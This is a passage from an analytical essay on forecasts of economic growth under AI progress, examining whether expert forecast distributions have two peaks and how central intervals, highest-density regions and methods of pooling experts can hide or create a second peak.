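For 2025–29, the median economist expects growth of 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Their average, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, is 2.5 percent, the same as the overall forecast. The ranges overlap heavily. The median 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.0 and 4.0 percent overall, and 1.2 and 5.5 percent under rapid progress.

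The forecasts for the late 2040s are more surprising, because the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario, even though machines have by then outperformed people at most tasks for fifteen years. In their written explanations, economists most often pointed to slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic partners, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

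### The survey's forecasts form one peak

The test requires the standard deviations and the distance between the means. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' answers for 2025–29 into one distribution for the rapid scenario and another for the slow and moderate scenarios together. The standard deviations are 1.98 points for the rapid scenario and 1.36 points for the slow and moderate scenarios.

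The distance between the means follows from the way the spread of a mixture divides into parts. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, obeys the equation

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{w\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)\sigma_2^2}_{\text{within scenarios}} + \underbrace{w(1-w)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}_{\text{between scenarios}}$$

The within-scenario part of the variance is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which scenario was coming. The between-scenario part comes from differences between the scenarios' means. Karger and colleagues found that 94.9 percent of the variance lies within scenarios and 5.1 percent between them. The overall standard deviation is 1.49 points, so the total variance is 2.23 and the between-scenario part is 0.11. With a weight of 0.14 for rapid progress, the means must be about one point apart.

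A single peak is guaranteed if the gap is no more than 2 × 1.36, or about 2.7, points. The gap here is one point, far below that limit, so these distributions form one peak whatever weights the scenarios get. At the economists' actual weight of 14 percent, a second peak would appear only if the gap reached about 4.9 points, which would require average growth of a little over 7 percent under rapid progress. For 2045–49, the gap is about 1.4 points and the distributions are even wider, so those forecasts also have one peak.

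The survey would have missed some kinds of second peak. Karger and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to each person's three percentiles, so an economist who expected either 3 or 15 percent growth under rapid progress would appear to have one wide peak. An outcome that a respondent gave less than a 10 percent chance could also lie entirely above the highest percentile on the form. The test therefore shows that economists don't attach separate peaks to slow and rapid AI progress, but not that every economist's own belief has one peak.

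### Where the peaks separate

The result is very different for the Anthropic scenarios, in which growth in 2030 is 2.4 percent (modest), 5.4 percent (substantial) or 15.4 percent (extreme). Korinek and colleagues gave no standard deviations, but those from the economists' survey can serve as an illustration.

The modest and extreme scenarios are 13 points apart, nearly five times the limit of 2.7, so they form two peaks at almost any weights. Even with a probability of 1 percent, the extreme scenario would produce a peak, about 1/140 as high as the main one. To be sure of merging the two scenarios into a single peak, a forecaster would need a standard deviation of at least 6.5 points within each.

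The modest and substantial scenarios, by contrast, have growth rates that differ by only 3.0 points. With equal weights and standard deviations of 1.36 points, that is just enough to form two peaks. The valley between them is less than 3 percent lower than the peaks, which is too shallow to notice on a chart.

The wide valley below the extreme scenario exists because Korinek and colleagues picked three points from a continuous range. If a forecaster added scenarios with growth of 9 and 12 percent, and gave all four scenarios from 5.4 to 15.4 percent the same weight and a standard deviation of 2 points, the valley would become a plateau. Whether a forecast based on this model has two peaks therefore depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the in-between inputs are, which the model does not determine.

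Lists of published forecasts have a similar gap. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates of the extra annual growth from AI. Twelve are at or below 2.8 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

The experts behind these numbers don't divide neatly into two camps. Anton Korinek co-wrote both the 2.8-point estimate and the 18-point one, which assumes that machines can do all work within twenty years. The 30-point figure comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of investment and automation. Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he doesn't predict 30 percent growth in the US over the next ten years. Erdil expects growth like that to take longer, and he has doubts about the model. The two highest numbers on the list are results under stated assumptions and aren't necessarily personal forecasts.

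Some researchers hold views that could easily have two peaks. Epoch AI has argued against high confidence that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues review, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. A forecast with those odds has two peaks unless it also treats moderately fast growth as quite likely, and the estimate doesn't show how they would divide the other 50 percent.

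### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation for the wide spread of forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters mostly agree about what very capable AI would do to the economy but disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Consistent with this view, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), his conference notes, calls for better theories and measurements of what AI can do, as well as more economic forecasts.

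The published estimates give him some support. Several of the low ones, including those for Europe by economists at the IMF and the European Central Bank, reuse Acemoglu's method. The IMF version also keeps his assumptions about how much work AI can affect and how much of that work firms will automate. The highest estimates assume that machines will eventually do nearly everything. If both kinds of model used the same assumption about AI's abilities, much of the gap between their estimates should close.

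Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the variance in the economists' forecasts further, to separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. For growth in 2025–29, the shares of the total are:

| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

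Economists appear to disagree more about AI's economic effects than about AI progress. The 16.1 percent reflects how much their growth forecasts differ for the same scenario, and the 0.3 percent below it, in the bottom right, reflects how much the probabilities they give the scenarios differ. The pattern is stronger for the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, where the two figures are 39.7 and 0.2 percent.

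Results from another panel support the same conclusion. In February 2026, respondents in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists in this survey had, but made much the same economic forecasts.

The 0.3 percent is less decisive than it looks, because disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is has little effect on growth forecasts when the expected boost to growth is small. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, that threefold difference changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress added 13 points, the distance between Anthropic's modest and extreme scenarios, the same disagreement would change the forecast by 1.7 points. Cunningham could be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy,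 even though he is wrong about the economists in this survey, most of whom don't expect that.

The 16.1 percent also has a problem, because it includes disagreements unrelated to AI. Two economists who forecast different growth in the slow scenario may disagree only about immigration or trade. Judging by the scenarios' weights and standard deviations, about three quarters of the variance within scenarios comes from the slow and moderate progress scenarios.

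A better argument for Karger and colleagues comes from comparing their rapid scenario with Anthropic's extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all work and adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, yet the median economist expects total growth of only 3.3 percent a year over 2025–29. These economists imagine AI at least as capable as Korinek and colleagues did, but they expect firms to adopt it more slowly or gain less from it. Cunningham himself counts adoption as an economic question.

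Karger and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses that could affect this conclusion. First, the survey form displayed past growth rates prominently, and respondents may have stayed too close to them. This could explain part of the narrow range of forecasts, and hiding the history from half the respondents would be an easy way to check. Second, the scenarios are broad. Each combines office work, research and robotics, and "rapid" covers everything from AI that only just meets the description to AI far beyond it. Two economists who seem to disagree about growth under rapid progress may be imagining AI with different capabilities, in which case part of the 16.1 percent is disagreement about AI.

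The written explanations suggest that this confusion was limited. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Anchoring is harder to rule out, because economists would give similar answers whether they reasoned from history or merely copied it.

The survey is good evidence about why mainstream economists differ, though their forecasts mostly lie within a point or two of each other. It is weaker evidence about why published estimates range from 0.07 to 30 points. Karger and colleagues say their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations about AI, and no group's median forecast is close to 30 points.

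### Vanguard's unlikely middle

The asset manager Vanguard has published a forecast in which the middle outcome appears to be the least likely. Its chief economist, Joe Davis, describes a tug of war between AI, which raises growth, and an ageing population and government deficits, which lower it. For long-run US growth, Vanguard gives these odds:

| Outcome | Annual growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
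| AI disappoints and demographics dominate | below 1.8% | 30–40% |
| Consensus forecast | 1.8–2.3% | 10–20% |
| AI succeeds and productivity surges | above 2.3% | 45–55% |

The table could seem to show two peaks even if the forecast had only one, because the middle band is only half a point wide and the other two have no outer limit. A single bell curve with a mean of 2.3 percent and a standard deviation of 1.36 points gives the three bands probabilities of 36, 14 and 50 percent, all within Vanguard's ranges. On that curve, the "unlikely" consensus band is right beside the peak. The same curve would give the band 26 percent if it ran from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, the range of Federal Reserve projections that Vanguard cites.

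The research behind the odds is mainly an argument that other forecasters are too sure of themselves. In *AI, demographics, and the U.S. economy*, Davis, Khang and colleagues built a model on US data going back to 1891 that separates slow forces, such as technology, demographics, deficits and globalisation, from the business cycle. They found that the slow forces account for about 60 percent of the variation in growth per person. Since 1920, average growth over ten years has ranged from below zero to above 6 percent, while professional forecasters in early 2024 clustered around 1.5 to 2 percent. Davis and colleagues conclude that there is "little support" for expecting the next decade to resemble the last. Any forecast as wide as the historical record, with one peak or two, would give a low probability to growth between 1.5 and 2 percent.

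Davis and colleagues have a reason to expect two distinct outcomes, because they think AI will either become a transformative technology like electricity or fall short. Vanguard expects AI to be more transformative than computers but less so than electricity. But the model's record contains only two such technologies, electricity and computers with the internet, which is too few to establish whether intermediate results are rare.

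Vanguard has since become more optimistic. In a news release on its outlook for 2026, it put the chance of 3 percent real growth "in the coming years" at about 60 percent, although it forecast only 2.25 percent for 2026. The bell curve that fits its earlier odds puts the chance of growth above 3 percent at about 30 percent. Even Vanguard's successful scenario would be ordinary growth by historical standards, since US growth averaged about 4 percent a year between 1951 and 1973.

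## Why a single interval misdescribes a two-peaked forecast

Forecasters usually summarise their uncertainty with a central interval, the range between two symmetric percentiles such as the 10th and the 90th. This works well when the forecast has one peak, because the likeliest values fall inside the interval and the unlikely ones outside. With two peaks, the interval can include values the forecaster thinks will almost never occur and leave out values she thinks quite likely. For example, a traveller who expects either a one-hour ferry trip or a four-hour drive could say the trip will take "one to four hours", but a friend who plans to meet her after two and a half hours will be 90 minutes late if she takes the ferry and 90 minutes early if she drives.

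### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster believes the economy will be in one of two regimes. Under ordinary growth, the annual rate follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Under explosive growth, the mean is 15 percent and the standard deviation is 3 points. She gives the explosive regime a 14 percent probability.

All of these numbers are invented except the weight, which is the average probability that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave to rapid AI progress. Unlike those economists, the forecaster in the example expects rapid progress to bring explosive growth.

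The probability that growth will be below some value *x* is

$$F(x) = 0.86\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-2.5}{1.5}\right) + 0.14\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-15}{3}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. To find the 90th percentile, start with the ordinary regime, which lies almost entirely below 10 percent growth and supplies 86 of the 90 percentage points. The other 4 must come from the explosive regime, and 4 is about 29 percent of 14. On a bell curve with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, 29 percent of the values are below 13.3, so that is the 90th percentile.

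The median is 2.8 percent and the mean is 4.3 percent. If the forecaster publishes her 10th and 90th percentiles, readers will see a range of 0.7 to 13.3 percent.

Growth rates between 6 and 11 percent make up 40 percent of that range, but the forecaster gives them a probability of only 2 percent. On her curve, growth of 7 percent is about 75 times less likely than growth of 2.5 percent and six times less likely than growth of 15 percent. Yet a reader might take 7 percent for her best guess because it is the midpoint of the range.

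The range also leaves out about 71 percent of the explosive regime's probability, which lies above 13.3 percent. The regime's peak, at 15 percent, is also outside the range. A finance ministry that planned for the whole published range would be prepared for 8 percent growth, which the forecaster hardly expects, but not for 15 percent.

### The endpoint that jumps

The upper end of the range is also very sensitive to the weight of the explosive regime. The table varies only this weight and keeps both bell curves the same.

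| Weight of the explosive regime | Median growth | 90th percentile | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 9% | 2.7% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| 11% | 2.7% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| 14% | 2.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% |

If the forecaster raises the weight from 9 to 11 percent, the 90th percentile nearly doubles, from 5.9 to 11.0 percent. Anyone comparing only her old and new ranges would see a dramatic revision, but she has barely changed her mind: her chance of growth above 10 percent has risen by only two percentage points. If she later raised the weight from 14 to 20 percent, a much larger change of opinion, the 90th percentile would move by less than two percentage points.

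The jump happens because the 90th percentile always has 10 percent of the probability above it. If the explosive regime has a weight of less than 10 percent, it fits entirely into that top tenth, and the endpoint stays in the upper slope of the ordinary regime. Once the weight passes 10 percent, the explosive regime no longer fits, so the endpoint has to cross the valley. If *p* is the weight of the explosive regime and *q* the endpoint, the speed of the crossing is

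$$\frac{dq}{dp} = \frac{F_{\text{ord}}(q) - F_{\text{exp}}(q)}{f(q)}$$

where *F*<sub>ord</sub> and *F*<sub>exp</sub> are the probabilities of growth below *q* in each regime, and *f* is the height of the combined curve. In the valley, *f* is close to zero, which makes the fraction very large. At a weight of 10 percent, the endpoint moves at a rate of nearly 6 points for each percentage point of weight. At 14 percent, the rate is less than half a point.

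The economists' average of 14 percent and their median of 10 percent happen to lie on either side of the steepest part. The example's range ends at 13.3 percent with the average as the weight and at 7.4 percent with the median, and anyone summarising the panel could defend either choice. As the weight rises across the middle half of the economists' answers, from 6.7 to 20 percent, the endpoint rises from 5.2 to 15 percent.

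A wider interval doesn't solve the problem. The 95th percentile jumps in the same way when the weight on explosive growth passes 5 percent, from 6.0 percent growth at a weight of 4 percent to 12.1 percent growth at a weight of 6 percent. Forecasters who give explosive growth a 5 percent chance would therefore have an unstable 95th percentile and a stable 90th that doesn't reflect that chance.

### Highest-density regions

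Statisticians have an alternative to the central interval. A highest-density region is the smallest set of values that holds a given probability. To find it on a graph, draw a horizontal line above the curve and lower it until the parts of the curve that rise above the line contain, say, 90 percent of the probability. The growth rates beneath those parts form the region:

$$R = \{x : f(x) \ge c\}, \qquad \text{with } c \text{ chosen so that } P(x \in R) = 0.9$$

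If the curve has two peaks, the region can consist of two separate pieces. In a 1996 paper quoted by SAS (2016), a maker of statistical software, Rob Hyndman argued that such regions are often the best way to summarise a probability distribution. Hyndman's program in *hdr_table* lists the ends of each piece and the highest point inside it.

In the worked example, the 90 percent region has two pieces. The first runs from −1.0 to 6.0 percent and holds 84 percent of the probability, and the second runs from 13.4 to 16.6 percent and holds 6 percent. Together they are about 10 points wide, while the central interval with the same probability, from 0.1 to 16.1 percent, is 16 points wide. The region includes both peaks and leaves out the valley between them.

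The 80 percent region is much less helpful because it runs from −0.2 to 5.2 percent and leaves out the explosive regime completely. That regime has a small weight spread over a wide curve, so its peak is about one-twelfth as high as the ordinary one, and the falling line doesn't reach it until the region holds about 84 percent of the probability. Most of the 20 percent of probability outside the 80 percent region is around 15 percent growth, but a reader who sees only "80 percent: −0.2 to 5.2" will probably imagine that it lies just outside those limits.

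Unlike the central interval, the highest-density region leaves out values nobody expects, but it can also leave out a whole regime. Whether it does depends on the region's percentage, which the forecaster chose by convention, and on the regime's weight. When the explosive regime has a weight of 10 percent, the second piece of the 90 percent region covers only 14.5 to 15.5, and at a weight of 8 percent that piece disappears.

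The region also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the forecaster reports the size of the economy after ten years at each growth rate, instead of the rate itself. An extra percentage point of growth adds more to the final size when growth is already fast, so the explosive regime is spread over a wider range of sizes and its peak is lower. The ordinary peak is then about 34 times as high as the explosive one, although her beliefs haven't changed. Percentiles don't have this problem, because the 90th percentile of growth always corresponds to the 90th percentile of size.

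### Why three percentiles cannot show two peaks

Many surveys ask respondents only for their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The forecaster in the example would answer 0.7, 2.8 and 13.3 percent, and nobody could tell from these numbers that her forecast has two peaks.

A forecast with one peak can have exactly the same three percentiles as the two-peaked forecast. One example is a lognormal curve shifted to start at 0.175 percent growth. It peaks near 0.7 percent, then falls steadily in a long right tail. It puts 13 percent of the probability between 6 and 11 percent growth, compared with 2 percent in the two-peaked forecast. It also gives a 5 percent chance of growth above 20 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in the two-peaked forecast.

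Reporting more percentiles would help reveal the second peak if they were in the right places. When a forecast has only one peak, the curve falls steadily beyond it, so each further 5 percent of probability covers a wider range of growth rates. The 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles of the lognormal are 9.8, 13.3 and 20.9, with gaps of 3.5 and 7.6 points. For the two-peaked forecast they are 5.9, 13.3 and 16.1, with gaps of 7.4 and 2.8 points. The second gap is narrower, which can't happen beyond a single peak. But this test works only if the surveyor picks percentiles close to where the second regime begins, which requires already having a good idea of its weight.

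Some economic surveys already ask respondents to assign a probability to each of several bands instead. Respondents to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters use nearly six bands on average, according to *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024). For growth under AI, the bands would have to extend far enough to separate growth of 6 percent from growth of 15 percent, which would both fall in a top band of "above 5 percent".

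Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each economist's percentiles, which could also have led them to discard two-peaked forecasts. To obtain the spread for slow and moderate progress, they subtracted the variance explained by rapid progress from the overall variance. In 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers, depending on the question, the result was negative, which is impossible for a variance, so they dropped those answers from the analysis. They suggest that either the respondents' beliefs were inconsistent or the fitted curves were wrong.

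The worked example shows how the curves could be at fault. If the explosive regime has a weight of 5 percent, the forecaster's overall percentiles are 0.6, 2.6 and 4.9. A bell curve fitted to these has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points and a variance of about 2.8. The distance between her two regimes alone contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 12.5², or 7.4, and subtracting that from 2.8 leaves a negative number. The procedure would therefore exclude her, even though her beliefs are consistent. It isn't known how many of the excluded economists were in this position, but probably few were, since most expected only modest growth even under rapid progress. Even so, a survey that looks for two-peaked forecasts shouldn't use a method that discards them.

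### People's intervals are too narrow

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows her own beliefs and states them accurately. In practice, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports that intervals that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time contain it as little as 50 percent of the time. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of research across several fields, found that experts also give ranges that are too narrow, whether researchers define expertise by experience, knowledge or job title.

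Professional economic forecasters also tend to be overconfident when they look more than a year ahead. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compared US forecasters' stated uncertainty with their actual errors between 1982 and 2022. At horizons of one to two years, the squared errors were two to four times as large as the forecasters' own variances implied, so a typical error was about 1.4 to 2 times as large as they expected. At horizons of less than a year, they were slightly too cautious. The estimates for the longer horizons are imprecise, and for inflation they are compatible with no overconfidence. A Berkeley study of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, summarised in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), found that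 forecasters were 53 percent confident in their predictions but right only 23 percent of the time.

The AI growth forecasts look up to 25 years ahead, much further than these tests, so they could easily be more overconfident still.

Experiments by Soll and colleagues suggest a reason why people give ranges that are too narrow, and it matters for forecasts with two regimes. The researchers asked people about quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Such a question involves both chance, because commutes differ, and ignorance, because few people know the true distribution of commutes. People gave ranges about as wide as the actual spread of the quantities. Well-calibrated ranges would have been wider, because people could also be wrong about where the whole distribution lay. The participants knew that their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to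 account for this in their answers.

Not knowing which growth regime is coming is the same kind of ignorance. Forecasters who make the same mistake about AI will allow for recessions and booms around 2.5 percent growth but forget that they could be wrong about the regime.

The best-known remedies may not help with that. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2022) tested several on general knowledge questions. Asking people to consider hypothetical bets, or reasons they might be wrong, had little effect. Automatically widening people's first range and asking them to start again from the wider one worked better. But if a forecaster considers only the ordinary regime, her first range is 0.6 to 4.4 percent, and doubling its width gives −1.3 to 6.3 percent. The new range covers more of the valley between the peaks but still none of the explosive regime.

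### Asking about each regime separately

A better way to elicit a two-peaked forecast is to ask for the probability of each regime first, then for percentiles within each. Statisticians who interview experts call this the extension method. O'Hagan describes it in *SHELF*, a set of guides and templates for such interviews, as judging one quantity by conditioning on another. Oakley's program *elicitMixture* follows the same order. The user enters how many values the conditioning quantity can take and how likely each is, then gives separate judgements for each value. The program fits a curve to each set of judgements and combines the curves into a mixture.

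The forecaster in the example would answer seven questions instead of three:

| Question | Ordinary growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this regime? | 86% (the remainder) | 14% |
| 10th percentile of growth, if it occurs | 0.6% | 11.2% |
| Median, if it occurs | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 90th percentile, if it occurs | 4.4% | 18.8% |

These answers show both peaks and the valley between them. If she lowers the probability of the explosive regime to 10 percent, the percentiles within each regime stay the same. She also has to state a probability for the regime she might otherwise have left out.

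It is less certain whether this makes forecasts more accurate. In *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), people estimated quantities from an almanac, either directly or by breaking each into components and recombining them. Breaking quantities down improved neither the accuracy of the medians nor the calibration. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and estimates built from components too high. A 2006 review, quoted in the forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found surprisingly few tests of the idea. Some favoured it, but the reviewers warned that breaking a question up can make answers worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole or the extra questions tire people out.

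None of this directly tests asking by regime, because almanac quantities don't come in regimes and the experiment measured accuracy, not whether the answers had the right shape. The reason to ask by regime is that three overall percentiles can't show that a belief has two peaks, however accurate the forecaster is.

The form used in this method can itself create the peaks it is meant to detect. If it offers only "ordinary" and "explosive" growth, with descriptions centred on 2.5 and 15 percent, a respondent's forecast will show little probability between them even if she considers 8 percent growth quite plausible. The regimes therefore have to cover every possibility without overlapping, and respondents need a way to add a regime.

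The interviewer can check for a false valley by asking the forecaster how likely growth between 6 and 11 percent is, preferably before showing her the combined curve. The answers in the table imply about 2 percent. If she says 10 percent, she has made her regimes too narrow or left out one in the middle, and she should revise them before publication.

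## How combining experts can erase or create a second peak

Published forecasts usually combine many people's answers. The method of combining them can remove a peak that some experts firmly believe in, or produce a two-peaked forecast that no individual expert holds.

### Two ways to average two experts

Suppose Anna is certain that growth will stay ordinary and Ben is certain that it will be explosive. Anna's forecast is the ordinary bell curve from the worked example, with a mean of 2.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Ben's is the explosive curve, with a mean of 15 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points.

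Quantile averaging takes the average of their growth rates at each percentile:

| Percentile | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.6% | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| 50th | 2.5% | 15.0% | 8.75% |
| 90th | 4.4% | 18.8% | 11.6% |

The result is a bell curve with a single peak at 8.75 percent. It gives a 73 percent chance to growth between 6 and 11 percent, although Anna gives that range a 1 percent chance and Ben gives it a 9 percent chance.

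A linear pool averages their probabilities instead. Ben thinks growth above 10 percent is 95 percent likely and Anna thinks it is practically impossible, so the pool gives it about 48 percent. Repeating this for every growth rate produces a curve with peaks at 2.5 and 15 percent growth. Only 5 percent of the probability falls between 6 and 11 percent growth.

If *F<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is expert *i*'s probability that growth will be below *x*, *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) is the same expert's growth rate at percentile *p*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the expert's weight, the two methods are

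$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x), \qquad Q_{\text{avg}}(p) = \sum_i w_i Q_i(p)$$

An averaged curve can be highest where both experts' curves are low. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* explains that the height of the averaged curve at each percentile is the harmonic mean of the heights of the experts' curves at their own values for that percentile. At the median, the method combines the height of Anna's curve at 2.5 percent growth with the height of Ben's at 15 percent and places the result at 8.75 percent, without using the height of either expert's curve at 8.75 percent.

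Whether this is sensible depends on why the experts disagree. If two people measure a room and get 4.0 and 4.2 metres, 4.1 is probably closer to the truth than either measurement. But if one friend remembers a wedding being in March and another remembers it being in September, it almost certainly wasn't in June. Anna and Ben are more like the friends, because they disagree about how the economy will work, not about the exact value of a measurement.

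Readers can also misread the linear pool. Its two peaks come from the disagreement between Anna and Ben, and they represent a reader's beliefs only if that reader thinks the two are equally likely to be right.

Linear pools can also blur a peak that every expert's forecast has. Suppose four experts each give explosive growth a 14 percent chance. Their forecasts for the growth rate if it happens are centred on 9, 12, 15 and 18 percent, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the pool, the four peaks merge into a plateau less than half as high as any one of them.

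### Fourteen experts in a hundred

Few panels split evenly, so suppose 86 of 100 experts agree with Anna and 14 agree with Ben. The table includes the two averages and a third common method, which takes the median of the experts' answers at each percentile.

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.7% | 2.8% | 13.3% | 13% |
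| Quantile averaging | 2.1% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 0.04% |
| Median of each percentile | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.4% | practically zero |

The linear pool reproduces the forecast from the worked example exactly. Quantile averaging shifts the whole curve upwards a little, but cuts the chance of growth above 10 percent from about 1 in 8 to about 1 in 2,600. With medians, the 14 experts' forecasts have effectively no influence on the result.

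Even 49 of them would have no influence on the published range. If two more experts joined them, the range would jump from 0.6–4.4 percent to 11.2–18.8 percent.

### Which average is more accurate

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two averages always have the same mean, which is 8.75 percent for Anna and Ben, but that quantile averaging always gives a narrower forecast. For bell curves with equal weights, the standard deviations follow from

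$$\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2 = \overline{\sigma_i^2} + \text{Var}(\mu_i), \qquad \sigma_{\text{avg}} = \overline{\sigma_i}$$

where a bar means the average over the experts. The pool's variance includes the variance of the experts' means, which measures how far apart they are. For Anna and Ben, it is 5.6 + 39.1 = 44.7, so the standard deviation is 6.7 points. With quantile averaging it is 2.25 points, and it would still be 2.25 if Ben expected growth of 50 percent.

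A narrower forecast is better if it still contains the actual outcome as often as it should. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested the linear pool and quantile averaging on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was too wide or too narrow. They concluded that it is a viable alternative and likely to be more useful under some conditions.

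This is good evidence for ordinary economic forecasting, where professional forecasters work from much the same data and mostly disagree by about a percentage point. But we can't learn from the test what to do when one group expects 2.5 percent and another expects 15.

Results from other fields are less encouraging. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* compared methods on data from 49 studies of expert judgement. Quantile averaging gave the most precise forecasts but was less reliable. In 28 of the 49 studies, a test at the 5 percent level would reject the hypothesis that its percentiles were accurate, when about two or three rejections would be expected by chance if they were. This gives some support to pooling experts' distributions instead of their percentiles, as the Classical Model taught in TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles* does. The model also gives more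 weight to experts who have performed well, which is hard to do for growth in the 2040s.

Linear pools also have a well-known flaw. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that if two or more different forecasts are each well calibrated, any weighted average of them is not. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says "50 percent" every morning. Another has a perfect radar and always says either 0 or 100 percent. Both are calibrated, but their average is either 25 or 75 percent, and it rains every time the average is 75 percent. The average is too close to 50 percent because it gives weight to the first forecaster, who knows less than the second.

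Ranjan and Gneiting recommend correcting the pool with a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, but nobody has such a record for explosive growth. Taylor and Meng describe another remedy, trimmed pools, which control the spread by leaving out some forecasts. In the panel of 100, dropping the 15 highest and 15 lowest forecasts would remove everyone who agrees with Ben.

The theorem also applies only if the individual experts are calibrated. Experts who are certain are calibrated only if they are always right. Anna and Ben can't both be right, so the theorem doesn't apply to their pool, although that pool may well be miscalibrated. And if experts' own ranges are too narrow, as they often are, the extra width of a linear pool makes up for some of their overconfidence. The case for narrowing the pool is therefore weakest when experts are overconfident and split between regimes.

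### What Karger and colleagues did with their answers

Karger and colleagues used both approaches in their survey of economists and AI experts. For the headline results, they took the median of each percentile separately, which they regard as the more accurate way to combine noisy answers. They cite a paper by Lichtendahl and colleagues in support, but its result is about averages of percentiles, not medians.

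*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* provides closer support. It found that taking medians gives better calibrated forecasts than averaging probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. The economists in the survey probably aren't independent, since they know the same literature and the form showed them all the same history of growth rates.

To show disagreement, Karger and colleagues also built a linear pool, by fitting a curve to each person's percentiles and averaging the curves. The two methods give these 90th percentiles for annual growth:

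| Forecast | Median of respondents' 90th percentiles | 90th percentile of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–29, overall | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Economists, 2025–29, if rapid | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Economists, 2045–49, if rapid | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| AI experts, 2025–29, if rapid | 6.5% | at the 10% cap |
| AI experts, 2045–49, if rapid | 9.3% | at the 10% cap |

The choice of method matters little for the economists, whose answers are close together, but it matters a lot for the AI experts. For the late 2020s under rapid progress, the AI experts' pooled forecast puts the chance of growth of at least 10 percent at about 10 percent or more, while the headline range stops at 6.5 percent. A minority of the AI experts must expect far faster growth than the median, and Karger and colleagues confirm that some forecasts were well above 10 percent.

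Part of the difference comes from the weights. In the pool for rapid progress, someone who gives that scenario a 20 percent chance counts twice as much as someone who gives it 10 percent. This weighting follows from the rules of probability, but it gives people who expect rapid progress more influence on the pool than on the medians.

The pool can also misrepresent individual forecasts. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each growth forecast because growth has no practical upper or lower limit, and they used other curves for bounded quantities such as the unemployment rate. But a bell curve is symmetric, so it poorly fits a forecast skewed by the possibility of explosive growth. The forecaster in the worked example gave percentiles of 0.7, 2.8 and 13.3. The best least-squares bell curve for her forecast peaks at 5.6 percent. It puts the chance of growth between 6 and 11 percent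 at 33 percent, when she put it at 2 percent, and it lowers her chance of growth above 15 percent from 7 percent to under 3 percent.

The next step is a cap, which counts any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent. Karger and colleagues introduced it to keep a few outlying forecasts from dominating the variance. If one respondent among 64 forecast growth of 100 percent, perhaps through a typing error, that answer would account for about 98 percent of the variance. But the cap also reduces a considered forecast of 30 percent to 10 percent. In the worked example, it would reduce the variance from 22 to 8.6, mostly by shrinking the distance between the two regimes, which is what someone looking for a second peak wants to measure. The published chart shows how much probability lies above 10 percent, but not how far above.

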